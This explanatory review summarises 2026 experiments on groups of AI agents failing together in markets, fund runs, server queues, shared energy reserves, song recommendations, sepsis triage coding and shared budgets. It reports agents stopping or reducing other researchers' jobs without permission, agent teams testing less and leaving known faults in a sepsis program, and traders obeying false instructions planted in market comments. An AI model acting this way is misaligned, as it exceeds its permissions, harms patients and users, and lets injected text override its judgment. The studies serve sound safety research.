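With all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the researchers replaced more of the random traders with AI. When every trader was a copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the average pricing error was about $1.33, compared with $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which placed smaller orders for the same gap between price and true value. The copies all bought when the share was too cheap, and buying together corrected the price.

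In a second experiment, every AI trader also received the same eight comments about the market in each round. In one version, the comments were general and mixed, and the AI traders still improved pricing. In the other, all eight comments claimed the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. When the share was worth $120, an agent that followed this instruction would aim for a price of about $92 to $96.

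When all the traders were AI agents and the comments were misleading, the pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market of only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the true value only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the comments were harmless.

Ross and colleagues ran each condition of this experiment only three times. The comments also contained an explicit but false instruction, so the experiment partly measured whether the models would obey it. A trader who reads a gloomy news report is freer to ignore it. Because the AI traders in each run shared both a model and a set of comments, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. A mixture of models might have made the same mistake after reading the same comments, as the researchers' theory predicts.

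### A run on a simulated fund

Agents can also fail together without reading anything false. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors who decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. A strong fund survives even if everyone leaves, and a very weak one fails whatever the investors do. A fund between these extremes survives if investors stay and fails if they all leave, as in a bank run.

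Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries each action many times and keeps a running estimate of what it pays. All of these investors withdrew, even from a strong fund. The researchers explain this as follows:

1. Withdrawing always pays a small amount. Staying usually pays more, but there is some risk that the fund defaults and pays nothing.
2. Each default during training lowers the program's estimate of what staying is worth.
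3. Once the estimate is low enough, the program stops choosing to stay.
4. It then collects no further evidence about staying, so it cannot correct the estimate.

Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. The programs developed the same bias because they used the same method and got the same kind of bad results, not because they copied each other.

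Investors that used language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund was neither strong nor weak, identical copies with identical instructions made different choices. Some predicted that the others would stay, and some predicted a run. Economic theory allows either outcome in this case, and the instructions didn't favor either. When the researchers gave each copy its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund's health, the copies' predictions became more alike and they took the same action.

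These results suggest that copies do not always act alike, and that giving them different information does not always make them act differently. In this experiment, the private information gave each copy a reason to choose, and most of those reasons favoured the same choice. The experiment covered only one simplified fund, so it cannot establish which type of program would be safer in a real market.

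Central banks have begun to prepare for such effects. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. But she said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly, and that AI-assisted cyber attacks were her more immediate concern.

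The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of a market-wide limit or off switch for trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse.

### When agents need to spread out

Correct information can also lead a group to a poor result if everyone uses it in the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and one last chance to run it. Server A could complete six jobs and server B could complete two. Server A had recently recovered from a failure. An outdated status report still listed it as unavailable, but every agent saw a record of a successful job there.

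If seven agents choose A and two choose B, the group completes eight jobs. If all nine choose A, it completes six, and none at B. An agent that joins the other eight at A has a two-in-three chance of success, but it would be certain to succeed at B. If the agents cannot coordinate and each chooses A with a probability of 74 per cent, they still complete 7.4 jobs on average.

None of the five models tested reached that figure. Copies of GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9. The agents had read identical text and responded to it with the same probabilities. This was a common-cause failure without a cascade, because the agents could not see each other's choices.

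The researchers then added a number to each agent's instructions without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. The two conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were divided among the groups.

| Jobs completed, out of a possible 8 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
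| No number | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| Same number for the whole group | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| Different number for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

GPT-6.1 Sol chose server A about 74 per cent of the time with shared numbers and 73 per cent with different ones, so individual agents were no better at choosing a server. The group did better with different numbers because its members no longer all made the same choice at once. Since the model and prompts were also practically the same, this is strong evidence that sharing an input can cause crowding by itself.

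Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna made almost no use of the numbers. Haiku used them when it was given an explicit rule that sent agents with a number below 0.22 to B and the rest to A, and it then completed 7.46 jobs. A looser rule that let the rest choose freely also helped Haiku, but it reduced GPT-6 Luna's total from 6.25 jobs to 5.25 because too many of the free agents also went to B.

The group lost nothing by sending every request to A when only six jobs were waiting or when it had a second round to try again. The loss occurred only when the agents made identical choices and there was little spare capacity.

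If agents react to the same reports of crowding, they can also move back and forth together. In another test by Ezaki and colleagues, both servers worked normally, and 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 went to A, which served six. The other ten then moved to B, which served two, and the remaining eight moved back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the counts, agents that were turned away mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

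Mori and Johnson tested agents on a small version of the El Farol problem. Four agents shared a resource with room for two and decided in each round whether to request it. Groups of larger models overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8 per cent. Agents that tossed coins would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent. But the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in the method of adding randomness, so model size may not explain the difference. Several of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

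In groups of three sharing a resource with room for one, agents told to be optimistic overloaded it in 89 per cent of rounds, and agents told to be cautious did so in 25 per cent. The optimists overloaded it because they requested it too often; their choices were hardly correlated from round to round. Three agents that each request the resource independently 80 per cent of the time would overload it in 90 per cent of rounds.

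If agents all ask for too much, giving them different numbers would help only if it also made them ask for less. The overload rate alone is not enough to tell whether the agents moved together or all asked for too much.

### A reserve that stops refilling

Overuse is more dangerous when it leaves less for later. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model manage electricity for four customers, each with a battery and surplus power during the day. After using their own power, the customers still needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from a shared reserve that could hold 60.

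The reserve refilled each day by

rS(1 − S/K),

where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity and r is a rate set by the researchers. Refilling is fastest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4, and stops when it is empty. If agents draw the reserve below half, each further withdrawal also reduces the next day's supply.

The three models tested, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, all kept the reserve at or very near half full when the fastest refill was at least 11 kilowatt-hours. When the researchers lowered the fastest refill to 9.17, the group emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, on average between the 14th and 20th of 24 rounds. The initial shortfall was only 1.83 kilowatt-hours a night, less than 5 per cent of the customers' total night-time demand, and the agents could have covered it by switching off some equipment.

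The AI agents were instructed to protect their own customer's supply for as long as the run lasted, and warned that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce its future capacity. The researchers calculated that the reserve would have stayed healthy if a single planner had applied one fixed rule to everyone, or if self-interested users had valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. Self-interested users who valued each round at 90 per cent of the one before would have drained the reserve, much as the AI agents did. Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the result, which looks more like short-sightedness.

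More reasoning before each decision cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46 to 10 per cent, but did not significantly improve the other two models' results. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test mixed groups or let the agents communicate. People also exhaust fisheries and pastures, so the experiment is better evidence about unmanaged resources than about the danger of identical agents.

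### Copies that follow earlier copies

In the server experiment, agents behaved alike without seeing what the others did. When later agents can see earlier choices, a small chance difference at the start can grow. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them.

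Each AI agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers created one population of 1,440 agents that chose without seeing any recommendations, and 16 separate populations of 720 agents that could see how many recommendations every song had received so far. In half of those 16 populations, the list also put the most recommended songs first.

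Without the counts, randomly chosen halves of a model's population recommended nearly the same songs in nearly the same proportions, but populations of the same model ended up with different favourites when the counts were included. In all 13 models, when the songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. Each recommendation made further ones more likely, which produced a cascade.

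The AI populations moved further from their independent choices than people did. By the study's measure, the average shift was about nine times the human figure when songs were listed in random order and four times when they were listed by popularity. Fifteen of the 16 human populations also corrected themselves over time, with later downloads matching the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones. The AI populations did not consistently do this when songs were listed by popularity.

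The comparison with people is loose because the tasks differed. The human participants listened to songs, could sample as many as they liked and downloaded their favourites, whereas the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. Hashemi and colleagues say that attributing the difference to AI would require a human study with the same design.

More capable models herded less. GPT-5 was close to the human level when songs were in order of popularity, while the small model Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far from its independent choices. This result need not conflict with Ross and colleagues' finding that capable models behave more alike, because they measured how similarly different models react to the same situation, whereas Hashemi and colleagues measured how far copies follow earlier copies.

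Capable models may rely more on their own assessments of a song, but those assessments may still resemble each other. If both findings hold more widely, better models would be less prone to cascades but more prone to failures with a common cause.

### When nobody checks the whole system

A team of agents might seem safer than a single agent because more of them could notice a fault. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this by having agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent wrote it all, or a manager agent divided the work among eight others. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

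The agents had two goals for the program, to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but could not meet both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and sending everyone else home would already cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

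Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those written by a single agent. The difference was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, at 3 points. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

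Teams tested the complete sepsis program less often than single agents did. They also noticed less often that it missed patients, and when they did notice, they tried less often to fix it. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who each leave an emergency to someone else. Across the five models, a single agent caught on average 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviors, only 4 points of the difference remained. The same explanation fitted the news task less well.

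Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out what a safe system must do, and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. In teams producing consulting proposals, a similar combination gave the best ethical scores with Claude Opus 4.1.

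The single agent is a debatable standard of comparison, since a team that saved more money also came closer to one of its two goals. The study covered only Claude models, and another Claude model judged from the records whether agents had tested or ignored a problem. The study also did not compare teams of identical agents with teams of different ones. It identified the division of work as the cause, and dividing work could leave the same gap in a team of different models.

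### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Either one agent read everyone's requests and managed the whole budget, or each researcher had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could send messages and 7 per cent when they could not. As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that did anything fell, from 66 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

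Some of the separate agents interfered with each other. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or reduced other researchers' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results.

Separate agents did much better when given priorities. In groups of four and eight, teams beat the single agent when an extra agent, instructed to put the most valuable jobs first, directed the others. In a simulated clinic, agents for urgent patients often offered a waiting list or a later appointment when they should have moved a routine appointment. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. A single agent without the clearer instructions succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time.

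In the clinic, Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded 81 per cent of the time when they relied on shared patient notes and could not send direct messages, compared with 69.5 per cent when they could.

These results support central coordination for sharing a limited resource, at least where one agent can see everyone's needs. The single agent had more information as well as more authority, so its better results do not prove that fewer agents are better in general. A central agent also adds a common cause of failure, because one mistake in its priorities affects every user. Paliskara and colleagues compared ordinary performance, so their results do not show how often such a mistake would happen or how bad it would be.

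### From small groups to real deployments

The researchers chose how many agents shared a resource, how much spare capacity it had and what every agent read, so the failure rates they found apply only to those conditions. Copies in real use have different users and tasks, which may lead them to different choices, as the private numbers did. But nobody has measured how often a widely read news story or a software update leads them to the same choice despite those differences.

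Small changes in presentation can greatly alter the results. Ezaki and colleagues told agents that the failed server might recover while the status report still listed it as unavailable. When the report was short, 1 per cent of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried the server, compared with 99 per cent when a longer version gave the same outdated capacities but labelled them as delayed. A company could not safely assume that either figure applies to its own system.

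The simulated markets also lacked some of the protections and dangers of real ones. They had only one stock, so arbitrageurs could not bring in buyers from elsewhere, and no exchange halted trading when the price moved too far. None of the traders used borrowed money, which has made real crashes worse by forcing traders to sell. Adding these features could make the outcome better or worse.

### When it helps to be the same

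It helps for agents to be alike when they need to agree, as drivers must about which side of the road to use, though it hardly matters which they choose. Copies of one model may settle on a convention like this without discussion, because each is likely to default to the same option. The same correction can also help all of them. When GPT-6 Luna agents relied on the outdated status report, they missed 61 per cent of their deadlines. A 69-word explanation that the server might recover cut this to 7 per cent.

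Whether similar behaviour helps depends on the task and on whether the shared information is right:

| | The task needs agreement | The task needs agents to spread out |
|---|---|---|
| **The shared information is right** | AI traders all buy a cheap share and move its price towards its true value. | Agents all choose the recovered server and leave the other idle. |
| **The shared information is wrong** | AI traders all believe misleading comments and move the price away from its true value. | Agents all avoid a working server because the status report is out of date. |

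Sharing good information can help a group of agents even when they should spread out. GPT-6.1 Sol agents completed 6 jobs when they shared the record of a successful job on server A, up from 2.1 without it, although two more jobs could have run on server B. Withholding the record to prevent crowding would have left the group worse off.

Agents can also make different choices while using the same model and following the same rule. The rule that sent Haiku agents with low numbers to server B worked because every copy obeyed it and each had its own number. A mixture of models might have followed it less consistently, as GPT-6 Luna's poor results with the looser rule suggest. When agents need to spread out, giving them different inputs may therefore be more useful than using different models.

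Giving agents different inputs protects against false information only if the inputs come from separate sources. Eight comments that repeat one false claim are no better than one, so giving each agent a different selection of them would not help. An agent with an independent estimate of the share's value could notice that the claim conflicts with it, provided its instructions allowed it to act on its own estimate.
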